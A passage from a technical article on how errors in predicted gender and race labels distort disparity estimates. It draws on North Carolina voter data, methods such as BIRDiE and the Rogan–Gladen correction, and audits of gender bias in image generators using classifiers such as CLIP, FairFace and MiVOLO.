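| 30% | 30% | 30.6% | 38.3% |
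| 50% | 25% | 25.9% | 41.7% |

The measured gap disappears in the first row and grows to almost 16 points in the last. In every row, the company hired 30% of women and 40% of men, and the tool made the same number of mistakes. An auditor who checked the labels against self-reported gender would find 87.5% accuracy in all three cases and could not tell them apart without also checking who was hired.

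The first row is particularly worrying. A company that discriminates most against the women whom the tool misreads would pass the audit.

### Why two labels hide how non-binary people fare

Suppose 20 non-binary people also apply, and the tool labels ten of them "woman" and ten "man". To keep the example simple, it now labels all women and men correctly. The auditor finds that the company hired 150 of the 510 people labelled "woman" and 200 of the 510 labelled "man".

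These figures fit a company that hired 30% of women, 40% of men and no non-binary applicants. They fit just as well with a company that hired 28% of women, 38% of men and all 20 non-binary applicants. The auditor has to work out three hiring rates from two measured ones, and so cannot tell a total ban on non-binary people from a strong preference for them.

A larger sample would have the same problem. Knowing from a survey that 20 applicants were non-binary would not help either, because the labels do not show whether any of those 20 got a job.

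### When predicted probabilities help

Many tools return a predicted probability, which an auditor can use as a weight. A person with a 0.8 probability of being a woman then counts as 0.8 of a woman and 0.2 of a man. This avoids forcing uncertain cases into one group, but it does not always give a better estimate of the disparity.

Suppose 1,000 applicants share a first name that belongs to women 80% of the time, and another 1,000 share one that belongs to men 80% of the time. The company hires 32% of the first group and 38% of the second. An auditor who knows only these figures can estimate the gap in hiring rates between men and women in at least three ways.

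With hard labels, everyone in the first group is a woman and everyone in the second is a man, so the gap is 6 points. With weights, the rate for women is 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 38% = 33.2%, the rate for men is 36.8%, and the gap is 3.6 points. Or the auditor can assume that a woman's chances do not depend on which of the two names she has, and likewise for men. The unknown rates must then satisfy two equations:

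0.8 × W + 0.2 × M = 32%

0.2 × W + 0.8 × M = 38%

The solution is 30% for women and 40% for men, a gap of 10 points.

Which estimate is correct depends on how the company decides.

| | Company treats women and men differently, whatever their name | Company reacts only to the name |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Hard labels | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Weighting | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Solving the equations | 10.0 | 10.0 |

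Weighting gives women and men who share a name the same hiring rate. This is exactly right if the company screens a list of names and never learns anyone's gender. But if the company interviews people and prefers men, it hires women less often than men with the same name, and weighting hides most of the gap.

The hiring figures do not show which case applies, because without any assumptions they are compatible with men being ahead by 46 points or women by 34. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) describe earlier work in which Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges and concluded that weak evidence about group membership cannot yield a reliable single estimate.

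Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that weighting is correct in large samples if the outcome is unrelated to the group among people with the same name, address or other evidence. Otherwise, the error in a group's rate is the average covariance between membership and outcome among people with the same evidence, divided by the group's share of the population, with the sign reversed. In the interview case, the covariance within each name is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−10 points), or −1.6 points. Dividing by women's share of one half and reversing the sign gives an error of +3.2 points, which is why the estimate was 33.2% instead of the true 30%.

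The error from hard labels is more complicated and can overstate or understate a disparity. Chen and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. One racial group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, so the true gap in approvals is 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone by the majority group in their neighbourhood would report a gap of 100 points. Weighting would give the correct 40, because the neighbourhood alone decides who gets a loan.

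Whether a method overstates or understates disparities matters in practice. A US regulator relied on predicted race in a case that led to a $98 million fine for a car-loan company, and critics argued that the method exaggerated disparities. Chen and colleagues tested it on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded applicants' self-reported race. They predicted race only from the make-up of each neighbourhood. Hard labels overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them.

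The overstatement arose mainly because the tool recognised Black and Hispanic applicants only if they lived in neighbourhoods where their group predominated. These applicants had lower approval rates than Black and Hispanic applicants elsewhere. Raising the probability required for classification from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63% and widened the overstatement. A face classifier could cause a similar error if it mainly recognised women with long hair and make-up, and employers treated those women differently from other women.

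For counting people, however, probabilities usually do better than hard labels, as with the ten faces that each had a probability of 0.6 for "woman". Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* by comparing the labels in a commercial database of US voters with the race that 6.4 million North Carolina voters had reported. The hard labels undercounted Black voters by 28.2%. Probabilities that were too low accounted for 16.3 points of this and the conversion to hard labels for the other 11.9. Keeping only labels with a probability of at least 80% dropped 32.1% of voters and made the undercount worse.

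Dong and colleagues also proved that hard labels can miscount groups even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. For tasks that need one label per person, they propose choosing all the labels together so that each group's total matches its summed probabilities. In North Carolina, this method reduced accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%. It removed the part of the undercount that came from hard labelling, but not the part that came from the probabilities.

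They generally advise keeping the probabilities whenever possible. That is sound advice for counts if the probabilities are calibrated, but an auditor who uses them as weights to measure a disparity may get a less accurate estimate than hard labels would give.

### A test on 19,998 voters

To test these methods, researchers need data on people whose true group, predicted group and outcome are all known. Pipal and colleagues had such data for race, not gender. North Carolina asks voters for their race when they register, and its public voter file lists it along with their party and year of birth. The researchers sampled 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters, plus 2,000 who had chosen another category, and used several tools to predict each voter's race.

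Some of the tools use census figures on how many people with each surname belong to each racial group. They can combine these with the racial make-up of a voter's county or neighbourhood, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Another tool, pyethnicity, was trained on the full names in voter files. The researchers also used three language models.

In the sample, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. The table shows the gap an auditor would have reported with each method, calculated from the errors reported in the paper. BIRDiE is a statistical model that estimates race and outcome together.

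| Source of the race predictions | Hard labels | Weighting | BIRDiE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 19.5 | 10.3 | 55.8 |
| Surname and county | 23.1 | 16.2 | 54.1 |
| Surname and neighbourhood | 28.9 | 22.2 | 54.9 |
| pyethnicity | 27.2 | 20.6 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.8 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 | – | – |

Hard labels understated the gap by 36% to 65%, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%. BIRDiE came within 3 points of the true gap with all three sets of predictions. The error from weighting resembles the interview case above, since Black and White voters with the same surname tend to differ in party, and weighting hides that difference.

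The precision formula explains most of the error in the first row. The surname tool labelled 82.0% of Black voters as White. Counting only Black and White voters, its precision was 54% for "White" and 88% for "Black", which gives a factor of 0.42 and a predicted gap of about 22 points, compared with the reported 19.5. Part of the remaining difference comes from voters in other groups whom the tool labelled White or Black.

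A method can estimate the gap between groups fairly accurately even when it miscounts the groups. Black voters were 25% of the sample. BIRDiE with surnames alone estimated their share at about 15%, but its estimate of the gap was only 2.9 points off. Weighting with pyethnicity's probabilities gave a share of 24.7% but found less than half of the gap. An auditor who chooses a tool by checking its totals could therefore pick the wrong one for measuring a disparity.

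*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIRDiE, a model that starts with each person's predicted race probabilities and a rough estimate of party registration rates in each racial group. It then updates each person's probabilities using their own party registration. If Black voters are more often Democrats, for example, the model raises the probability that a Democrat with an ambiguous surname is Black. It recalculates the registration rates from the new probabilities and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. In a sample of one million North Carolina voters, the true gap was 54.6 points. Hard labels gave an estimate of 32.5, weighting gave 24.1, and the better of two BIRDiE versions gave 48.5.

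BIRDiE relies on the same kind of assumption as the two equations for hiring. Among people of the same race in the same place, surname must be unrelated to the outcome, so White voters named Smith and White voters named Thomas must be equally likely to register as Democrats. McCartan and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if someone discriminates by name. It also fails when a broad category such as "Asian" combines groups with different surnames and different outcomes. Weighting is the better choice when a manager sees only written applications and the auditor bases the predictions on everything the manager saw.

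The choice of model also affects the measured gap. Pipal and colleagues found that BIRDiE understated the gap by 12 points when it estimated separate registration rates for each county and the predictions were based on surnames alone. Half of the counties had fewer than about 80 voters in the sample, too few to separate the groups. The choice of model mattered much less when the predictions included the neighbourhood. However, when location is known to violate the assumptions, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests using surnames alone, although this makes the estimate less precise.

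No equally good test exists for gender. Pipal and colleagues have no outcomes to compare in their own gender data, and they list gender among the cases for which nobody has validated a method of estimating disparities from predicted labels. North Carolina's voter file also records gender, so researchers could try a similar test there with first names.

BIRDiE's assumption would be harder to defend for gender. Surnames and addresses are almost useless for predicting whether an American is a woman or a man, so the model would have to rely on first names, which also reflect age. Women called Dorothy are on average older than women called Madison and may differ from them in party or pay for that reason. With faces, the auditor would have to assume that women who are hard to classify fare no differently from other women of the same age and background, but an audit of discrimination by appearance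 is meant to test that assumption.

The percentages from the voter study do not apply to gender either, because many first names are much more informative about gender than surnames are about race. If a tool has a precision of 97% for both women and men, and its errors are unrelated to the outcome, the measured gap would be 0.94 times the true gap.

### When missing labels distort a gap

Missing labels can distort a gap as well as a count, even if every label the tool gives is correct. In the hiring example, suppose the tool leaves the 100 hard-to-read women unlabelled and labels everyone else correctly. If the company hired 10% of those women and 35% of the others, the auditor would compare 35% with the men's 40% and report a gap of 5 points instead of 10.

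The measured age gap between White and Black voters also changed. White voters were on average 54.4 years old and Black voters 50.1, a gap of 4.3 years, but Claude Haiku's labels gave a gap of 10.3 years. Of the labels Haiku gave, 89.3% were correct, a higher share than for any other tool, but it labelled only about a third of White voters and a quarter of Black voters. On the voters Haiku labelled, pyethnicity was slightly more accurate, at 90.0%.

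Pipal and colleagues knew everyone's self-reported race, so they could separate the two sources of this error. They corrected Haiku's labels but kept only the voters it had labelled. The gap was still 4.4 years too large, so missing voters accounted for that much of the error and wrong labels for the remaining 1.6 years or so. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, so dropping them made Black voters look younger than they were. One possible reason is that distinctive first names are more common among younger people, though the study could not confirm this.

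Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity's brought the estimated age gap to 4.2 years, almost exactly right. But it made the estimated gap in party registration less accurate, reducing it from 33.8 to 26.7 points, because pyethnicity's labels were less accurate for those voters. Neither approach is safer for every outcome. For gender, Pipal and colleagues advise reporting results both with and without a second tool, and using a sample of people of known gender to find out which way each result is biased. Citation studies that drop authors with unclear names seldom do this.

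### Correcting a result with known error rates

An auditor who knows a tool's error rates can run the first formula backwards, as in the earlier example of a classifier with a "non-binary" label:

true share of women = (measured share − error rate for men) / (recall for women − error rate for men)

For the 1,000 applicants, this gives (42.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 0.5, the correct 50%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It fails when the recall for women equals the error rate for men, because the tool then labels women and men "woman" at the same rate.

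The precision of the correction depends on how well the error rates are measured. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true share could be from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the study that measured the test's error rates, which included only 32 people without HIV.

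Error rates from the wrong population won't reliably correct a measured disparity, however precise they are. In a group with equal numbers of Chinese women and men, Genderize.io would label 35% as women. An auditor might correct this with the error rates for the whole survey, about 6.6% for women and 1.9% for men, and get (35 − 1.9) / (93.4 − 1.9), or 36%, which is still 14 points too low. With the error rates for Chinese scholars, 43% for women and 13% for men, the same formula gives (35 − 13) / (57 − 13), or the correct 50%.

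Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer, which shows that the assumed error rates are wrong. If a tool labels 4% of people "woman", and the auditor assumes a recall of 80% for women and an error rate of 5% for men, the corrected share is −1.3%. Edwards and colleagues recommend discarding such combinations. But a result like 36% looks plausible, and the auditor cannot tell from the calculation that it is wrong.

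Correcting a gap in outcomes requires separate error rates for each outcome. At the company that hired only 10% of the misread women, the measured gap was about zero. The auditor can use the formula to estimate the share of women among the hired and among the rejected, then calculate the hiring rates from those shares. If the auditor applies the overall recall of 80% for women to both groups, the corrected gap is still about zero.

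The tool actually recognised 93% of the women the company hired (140 of 150) but only 74% of those it rejected (260 of 350). With these separate recognition rates, the formula gives 150 women among the 350 people hired and 350 among the 650 rejected, which yields the correct hiring rates of 30% for women and 40% for men. To measure the two recognition rates, the auditor needs self-reported gender from both hired and rejected applicants. The auditor cannot get these rates from a test that the vendor ran on other people.

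Fabris and colleagues estimate a group's share separately among people who received a favourable decision and people who did not, without having to label individuals reliably. In five sets of experiments, which included populations that differed from the training data, their methods worked better than both hard labels and weighting. Some estimated the disparity well but were poor at guessing any one person's group, which reduces the risk that someone will reuse them to classify individuals. But the methods still learn from a sample of people whose group is known, and if that sample records only women and men, they cannot estimate how non-binary people fare.

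## Auditing image generators: seven automatic tools against human labels

An image generator, or text-to-image model, makes pictures from a written description (a prompt). To audit one for gender bias, researchers write prompts that don't specify a gender, such as "a photo of a CEO", and generate many pictures from each. A gender classifier labels the people in the pictures, and the researchers turn the counts into a score. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks the labelling step by comparing scores from seven automatic tools with scores based on hand labels for 6,000 generated pictures.

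They took two scores from earlier audits. The first describes a single prompt:

prompt bias score = (pictures of men − pictures of women) / (pictures of men + pictures of women)

It runs from −1 (only women) to +1 (only men). The second describes the whole generator:

model bias score = average of all prompt bias scores, ignoring plus and minus signs

A generator that draws only men as engineers and only women as nurses gets a model bias score of 1, the worst possible, even if it draws as many women as men overall. The score also treats an even split as fair for every prompt. In the US workforce figures that *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses, 87% of nurses are women, so a generator that matched that share would score 0.74 on "nurse".

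The model bias score also depends on the number of pictures per prompt. A generator that is equally likely to show a man or a woman will seldom produce exactly ten of each in twenty pictures, so it would score about 0.18 on average. With three pictures per prompt it would average 0.5, and with one it would always score 1. A tool that discards many pictures can therefore raise the score without mislabelling anyone.

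### What the human annotators found

Lyu and colleagues chose 100 words: 40 professions, 30 personality traits and ten each of activities, objects and places. They put each word into a prompt such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer" and generated 20 pictures per prompt with each of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0.

Two annotators labelled every picture independently and then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They labelled a picture "low-quality" if they could not judge a gender because it showed several people or nobody, or the face was hidden or blurred.

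| Generator | Men | Women | No gender judged | Model bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 68.80% | 12.90% | 18.30% | 0.752 |
| SD3 | 72.80% | 20.00% | 7.20% | 0.730 |
| Dreamlike | 48.90% | 39.15% | 11.95% | 0.631 |

The annotators could not judge a gender in 749 pictures, or 12.48% of the total. Dreamlike has a high bias score because most individual prompts gave lopsided results. It generated only women for "real estate agent" and "brave", and only men for "banker" and "poor". Its overall split still looks nearly balanced, with men making up 55.5% of the people whose gender the annotators could judge.

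Small samples explain little of this. The prompt bias score was above 0.2 or below −0.2 in about 90% of the 300 combinations of prompt and generator. A generator equally likely to depict a man or a woman would score that far from zero by chance in roughly a quarter of cases.

### The seven tools

CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text, compared each picture with "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and chose the closer one. Two variants tried to discard pictures in which gender is hard to judge. CLIP-Prob dropped pictures without a face, then those for which CLIP's confidence was below 90%. CLIP-Uncertain dropped pictures that looked more like an object than a person, and added a third description, a person "with an uncertain gender". BLIP-2, a vision-language model, answered a question about whether the person looked male or female. The other three tools, Face++,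 MiVOLO and FairFace, are dedicated classifiers. Face++ returned no labels for SD3's pictures.

The next table shows how many clear pictures each tool kept, how many unclear ones it discarded, and how often it was right about the clear pictures it kept. All figures are percentages.

| Tool | Clear pictures kept | Unclear pictures discarded | Men correct | Women correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
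| CLIP | 100.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 95.5 |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1 | 98.1 | 99.7 | 94.3 | 98.2 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2 | 45.1 | 96.5 | 37.4 | 78.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7 | 38.3 | 98.8 | 88.3 | 96.6 |
| Face++ | 97.9 | 71.2 | 98.1 | 77.1 | 91.6 |
| MiVOLO | 98.9 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 81.4 | 94.0 |
| FairFace | 98.4 | 71.6 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 95.8 |

Every tool did worse on women. The table below shows how far each tool's model bias score was from the score based on human labels, as a percentage of the latter. The last column gives the average error in the prompt bias scores, averaged across the generators.

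| Tool | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike | Average error per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −8.8% | −4.0% | −4.9% | 0.13 |
| CLIP-Prob | +9.0% | +8.8% | +27.0% | 0.49 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | +8.1% | +4.7% | +13.8% | 0.39 |
| BLIP-2 | +5.9% | +3.4% | +4.9% | 0.24 |
| Face++ | +2.1% | – | −5.9% | 0.14 |
| MiVOLO | +0.9% | −1.9% | −2.9% | 0.15 |
| FairFace | +1.5% | −0.6% | −5.6% | 0.08 |

### How the most accurate tool gave the worst score

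CLIP-Prob had the highest accuracy, 98.2%, but the largest errors in the model bias score. It reached that accuracy by keeping only easy pictures, discarding 4,244 clear ones, or about four fifths. It overstated Dreamlike's bias by 26.95%, reporting 0.801 instead of 0.631. Dreamlike is the least biased of the three generators, but CLIP-Prob placed it second, ahead of SD3.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the effect to the discarded pictures, and the way the score is calculated explains part of it. CLIP-Prob kept about 1,000 clear pictures for 300 combinations of prompt and generator, leaving only three or four for each instead of 17 or 18. Having so few pictures inflates the score most for prompts that are close to even, which would explain why the least biased generator was affected most. CLIP may also be most confident about stereotypical pictures, which would make the ones it kept more one-sided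 than the rest. The published results do not separate these two causes.

The usual way to validate CLIP-Prob, comparing its labels with human ones, would not reveal any of this to an auditor. The study that introduced the tool reported 98% agreement with human labels, and Lyu and colleagues found almost the same figure. Small language models looked accurate on Chinese names for the same reason. The share of pictures that CLIP-Prob discards may vary between audits, because CLIP's confidence can change with the wording of the two descriptions.

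Plain CLIP, by contrast, discards no pictures, so it assigns a gender even to a picture of an empty room. It understated the bias of all three generators, most of all for SDXL, which had more unclear pictures than the others. As a result, it also got the order wrong, ranking SD3 (0.701) as more biased than SDXL (0.686).

CLIP-Uncertain correctly labelled only 37.4% of the women it kept. Its model bias scores were still closer than CLIP-Prob's to the scores from human labels, partly because the score ignores which gender the images skew toward. If a prompt produces 20 women and a tool labels them all men, the prompt contributes 1 to the model bias score either way.

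### How errors cancel

MiVOLO came closest to the human labels on the model bias score, with an average error of 1.9% across the three generators, against 2.5% for FairFace. But it did worse than FairFace on individual prompts. On Dreamlike's pictures, its average error per prompt was 0.209, against 0.108 for FairFace. Relabelling one of a prompt's 20 pictures changes its score by 0.1, so these errors are equivalent to about two mislabelled pictures per prompt for MiVOLO and one for FairFace.

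A tool can be wrong about every prompt but right about the total. In an invented example, a tool labels all men correctly but labels one woman in five as a man.

| Prompt | Men and women | True score | Labelled men and women | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 and 5 | +0.5 | 16 and 4 | +0.6 |
| B | 10 and 10 | 0.0 | 12 and 8 | +0.2 |
| C | 5 and 15 | −0.5 | 8 and 12 | −0.2 |
| Average, ignoring signs | | 0.33 | | 0.33 |

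Mislabelling women as men makes a prompt look more biased if it mostly produces men, and less biased if it mostly produces women. This probably explains why, in Lyu and colleagues' results, Face++, MiVOLO and FairFace all overstated the bias of SDXL, which seldom generates women, and understated that of Dreamlike, which generates many. All three tools mislabel women more often than men. They therefore exaggerated the difference between the two generators. SDXL's measured bias was 0.121 higher than Dreamlike's with the human labels, and 0.167 higher with FairFace's.

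A simple count of women goes wrong in a different way. Suppose women make up 27.6% of the people in 1,000 clear pictures, about their share in this dataset. FairFace labels 98.7% of men and 88.3% of women correctly.

| | People | Labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 276 | 244 |
| Men | 724 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 253 |

The audit would report 25.3% women. The error would be larger for a more balanced generator. With the same error rates, FairFace would measure SDXL's 15.8% women as 15.0%, and Dreamlike's 44.5% as 40.0%. A developer who raised a generator's share of women from 15.8% to 44.5% would therefore see a gain of 25 points instead of 29.

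### An improved tool and a correction

Lyu and colleagues combined the parts that worked into a new tool, CLIP-Enhance. It uses face detection to discard pictures without a clear face, and it also discards those in which the second-largest person takes up more than half the area of the largest. It then crops the picture to the main person and uses CLIP to classify that person's gender. Its model bias scores differed from the human ones by 0.5% to 1.2%, and its average error per prompt was 0.06, the lowest of any tool.

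CLIP-Enhance kept 97.5% of the clear pictures and discarded 82.9% of the unclear ones. It correctly labelled 92.4% of women and 99.0% of men. The researchers designed it after studying the other tools' mistakes on these 6,000 pictures and tested it on the same pictures, so it may do worse on others.

An auditor can correct a classifier's count using its known error rates, without building a better tool. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) did this in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, with the formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. They had people label thousands of generated faces, then compared the true share of women with the classifier's count. For the face generator StyleGAN2, the true share was 64.2%. A classifier with 97% accuracy gave 61.0%, and the correction raised this to 63.8%.

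Teo and colleagues warn that some published improvements in the fairness of generators are smaller than the errors in measuring fairness. One method reported an improvement of 2.35%, while the smallest measurement error in their comparable tests was 4.98%. The warning is fair for any single measurement, but less so for a before-and-after comparison, because a classifier that makes the same mistakes on both versions of a generator shrinks the difference between them rather than creating one. A false improvement could still arise by chance, or because the new version draws women whom the classifier recognises more easily.

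The correction also needs error rates that apply to the images being audited. Teo and colleagues measured CLIP's error rates on photographs of celebrities, where it mislabelled 0.2% of women and 2.5% of men. Those rates worked well on portraits from Stable Diffusion. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", CLIP classified 20.3% of the portraits as women. The corrected figure was 18.7%, and the true figure was 18.6%.

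On Lyu and colleagues' pictures, however, CLIP mislabelled 9.9% of women and 2.6% of men. If 27.6% of the people were women, CLIP would label 26.7% as women, and correcting this with the celebrity error rates would give 24.9%, which is further from the true share. Celebrity photographs are more like generated portraits than generated scenes of people at work or at a bus station.

The wording of a prompt can change the measured share of women much more than classifier error does. In Teo and colleagues' test, women appeared in 54.8% of Stable Diffusion's pictures for "a person" but only 22.6% for "one person". CLIP's largest error on any of these prompts was less than two points. Every prompt in Lyu and colleagues' study begins "a photo of one real person", so the wording may have contributed to the large share of men. That would not affect the comparison of tools, because they all labelled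 the same pictures.

### Recent audits that count women and men

Several recent audits still count women and men, and they handle unclear pictures differently. *Newer Is Not Fairer*, from September 2026, ran DeepFace with a setting that makes it label a picture even when it finds no face. The researchers say that all their pictures had faces, but with this setting a label is not evidence of one. One of the generators they tested, SDXL, produced the most pictures without a clear subject in Lyu and colleagues' study. DeepFace labelled 81.0% of SDXL's pictures male and 70.1% of SD3's. Among the people whose gender they could judge, Lyu and colleagues' annotators also found more men for SDXL (84%) than for SD3 (78%), so the ranking of these two generators is more reliable than the exact percentages.

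*BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for social biases in image generators, uses a vision-language model fine-tuned on the FairFace photographs. If the model returns "unknown" or detects no valid subject, the software tries again, and it discards the picture after repeated failures. This removes pictures of empty rooms, but it could also remove pictures of people whose gender is hard to read. Readers need to know how many clear pictures the software discards, because accuracy on the remaining ones would not reveal a problem like CLIP-Prob's.

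*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) used hand labelling instead of classifiers. It covered 15,000 pictures of people in hospital professions, generated with six models, including FLUX, Qwen and SDXL. Only 68 pictures had to be replaced, because they showed both men and women or nobody. Even if all 68 came from SDXL, they would be about 3% of its pictures, compared with 18.3% in Lyu and colleagues' study, so newer generators are not the main reason for the low number. The two studies used different prompts and rules. *Beyond the Prompt* kept pictures in which a surgical mask hid part of the face, and its authors voted on the gender.

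Midjourney, a commercial generator, also draws mostly men. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a test with 67 occupations and two styles of prompt that didn't mention gender. Midjourney drew a man in 73.9% of the 134 results. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the work. With one result per prompt, these figures can show an overall tendency but are weak evidence about any single occupation, and a model bias score would be 1 whatever the generator drew.

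### What counts as a correct label

A label for a generated person can be wrong only about perceived gender, so human labels are better evidence here than in an audit of real photographs. But two annotators are a small sample of viewers. If 60 of 100 viewers see a woman and 40 see a man, an accurate description would report that disagreement. Dong and Wang note that the tool cannot misgender anyone in this setting, although using it still reinforces the idea that gender can be read from appearance.

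In Lyu and colleagues' audit, if the two annotators still disagreed about a picture after discussing it, they labelled it "low-quality", the same label they gave to empty rooms. They also had a label called "Others" for cases such as a non-binary appearance, but "male", "female" and "low-quality" account for 100% of the pictures in the published results, so "Others" is empty. The audit would therefore have dropped a picture of an androgynous person as "low-quality" if the annotators could not agree on the person's gender.

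This probably affected few pictures, since the annotators seldom disagreed. *Beyond the Prompt* reports no androgynous people among its 15,000 pictures and describes the figures as having strongly marked sex characteristics. If that is typical, leaving out non-binary appearance barely changes the bias scores. But it hides something an audit could have reported, which is that these generators almost never draw anyone who does not look clearly like a man or a woman. A generator that drew ten people who clearly looked like men and ten who clearly looked like women for every prompt would get a perfect score of 0.

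Counting labels also fails when a user asks for a transgender or non-binary person. *Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023) compared three generators' pictures for prompts with cisgender and non-cisgender identity terms. The generators consistently showed some non-cisgender identities as less human, more stereotyped and more sexualised. Non-cisgender people surveyed for the paper were particularly concerned about misrepresentation. A two-label tool would count a degrading picture of a trans woman the same way as a respectful one.

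### Comparing pictures with reference groups

Some researchers avoid gender labels by comparing pictures with one another. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) first generated 2,040 reference pictures with DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. The 68 prompts combined 17 ways of describing or omitting ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or just "person". Software converted each picture into a list of numbers representing its visual features, then sorted the pictures into 24 groups by similarity. The researchers then generated pictures of 146 professions and matched each picture to the closest group.

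This procedure never labels anyone a woman or a man. The largest group took in 40.1% of the profession pictures, and its reference pictures came mainly from prompts for White men or for people of unspecified gender. An auditor can report that a generator's pictures of laboratory technicians cluster in this group without deciding any technician's gender.

Luccioni and colleagues reintroduced gender when they compared their results with US employment figures. They combined all the groups in which "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms. In the professions with a middling share of women, 47.1% of US workers were women, but only 6.0% of DALL·E 2's pictures fell into the combined groups. This comparison treats membership of a group as a substitute for being a woman. Dong and Wang accept that reference groups avoid some of the problems of direct classification, but they count the use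 of any such substitute, whether a group of similar pictures or hair length, as gender prediction.

The substitute also merges women with non-binary people. Luccioni and colleagues list ten of the most common groups. Four of them, which together contain 25.5% of the profession pictures, have "woman" as one of their top two gender terms. In three of these four, which contain 18.0% of the pictures, the other top term is "non-binary". Most of the pictures that the comparison counts towards women therefore also resemble the pictures the generators make when asked for a non-binary person.

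One smaller group, with 1.3% of the pictures, has "non-binary" as its only top gender term. The reference pictures came from the generators themselves, so a picture in this group resembles what the generators draw when asked for a non-binary person. Ungless and colleagues found that generators stereotype some of these identities, so the pictures may not show how non-binary people look, and the 1.3% does not measure the share of non-binary people.

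Luccioni and colleagues also used software to caption the pictures. They didn't ask it about gender, but 97.7% of the captions mentioned gender. Fewer than 1% used a neutral word such as "person", and none used "non-binary", so an auditor who counts words in captions is in practice using a two-label gender classifier.

### Counting clothes and poses

Another approach puts the gender in the prompt and measures what else changes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, gave three generators pairs of prompts such as "A woman riding a bike" and "A man riding a bike". People checked the pictures for 15 items of clothing and accessories. For each item, the researchers subtracted its frequency in the men's pictures from that in the women's. The generator's score is the average size of these differences. If 30% of the pictures for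 "a woman" showed a dress and none of those for "a man" did, the difference for dresses would be 0.30.

This method needs no gender label for the picture, because "woman" refers only to the word in the prompt. It can also reveal patterns that counting women would miss. For example, when the prompts named an item of clothing, all three generators failed to put men in dresses, and two struggled to draw women in ties. But the method cannot show how often a generator draws a woman when the prompt asks for "a CEO".

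Bad pictures can also distort this score. When the prompt didn't mention clothing, the generator CogView2 had the smallest difference between women and men, 0.02, compared with 0.05 for DALL·E 2 and 0.07 for Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues warn against calling CogView2 the fairest, because it drew recognisable clothing less often and matched the prompts less well, which left fewer differences to find.

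Checking clothes by hand is slow, so the researchers also trained software to do it. The software put the three generators in the right order both with and without clothing in the prompt. It was less reliable for single items. For DALL·E 2's pictures with clothing in the prompt, its ranking of the 15 differences had a correlation of only 0.23 with the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Many of the true differences in this case were close to zero, which makes them hard to rank.

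Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, identified the relevant details from the pictures instead of listing them in advance. They asked four generators for a man and a woman in the same job, starting from the same random noise, so that only the gender word differed. A vision-language model, told never to infer gender, described each person's activity, gaze, posture and clothing. The researchers then subtracted the differences that appeared when the prompt named no job. The pictures tended to show men doing the work and women posing for the camera. The difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named a job, and it was larger in jobs where few women work.

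Telling the model to ignore gender does not guarantee a neutral description, because the image still shows the person. The model might describe the same half-smile as "posing" on a woman and "concentrating" on a man. Chakraborty and colleagues reduce this risk by using separate software for some measurements, such as whether a tool is touching the person's wrist.

The researchers' remedy makes the generator follow the average of "man" and "woman" during the first steps of drawing a picture, and only then the gender in the prompt. This removed 79% to 97% of the difference in features such as pose and activity. If the switch comes too late, the picture may show the wrong gender, so the researchers used CLIP as a gender classifier to choose when to switch. CLIP's errors on women could therefore affect that choice.

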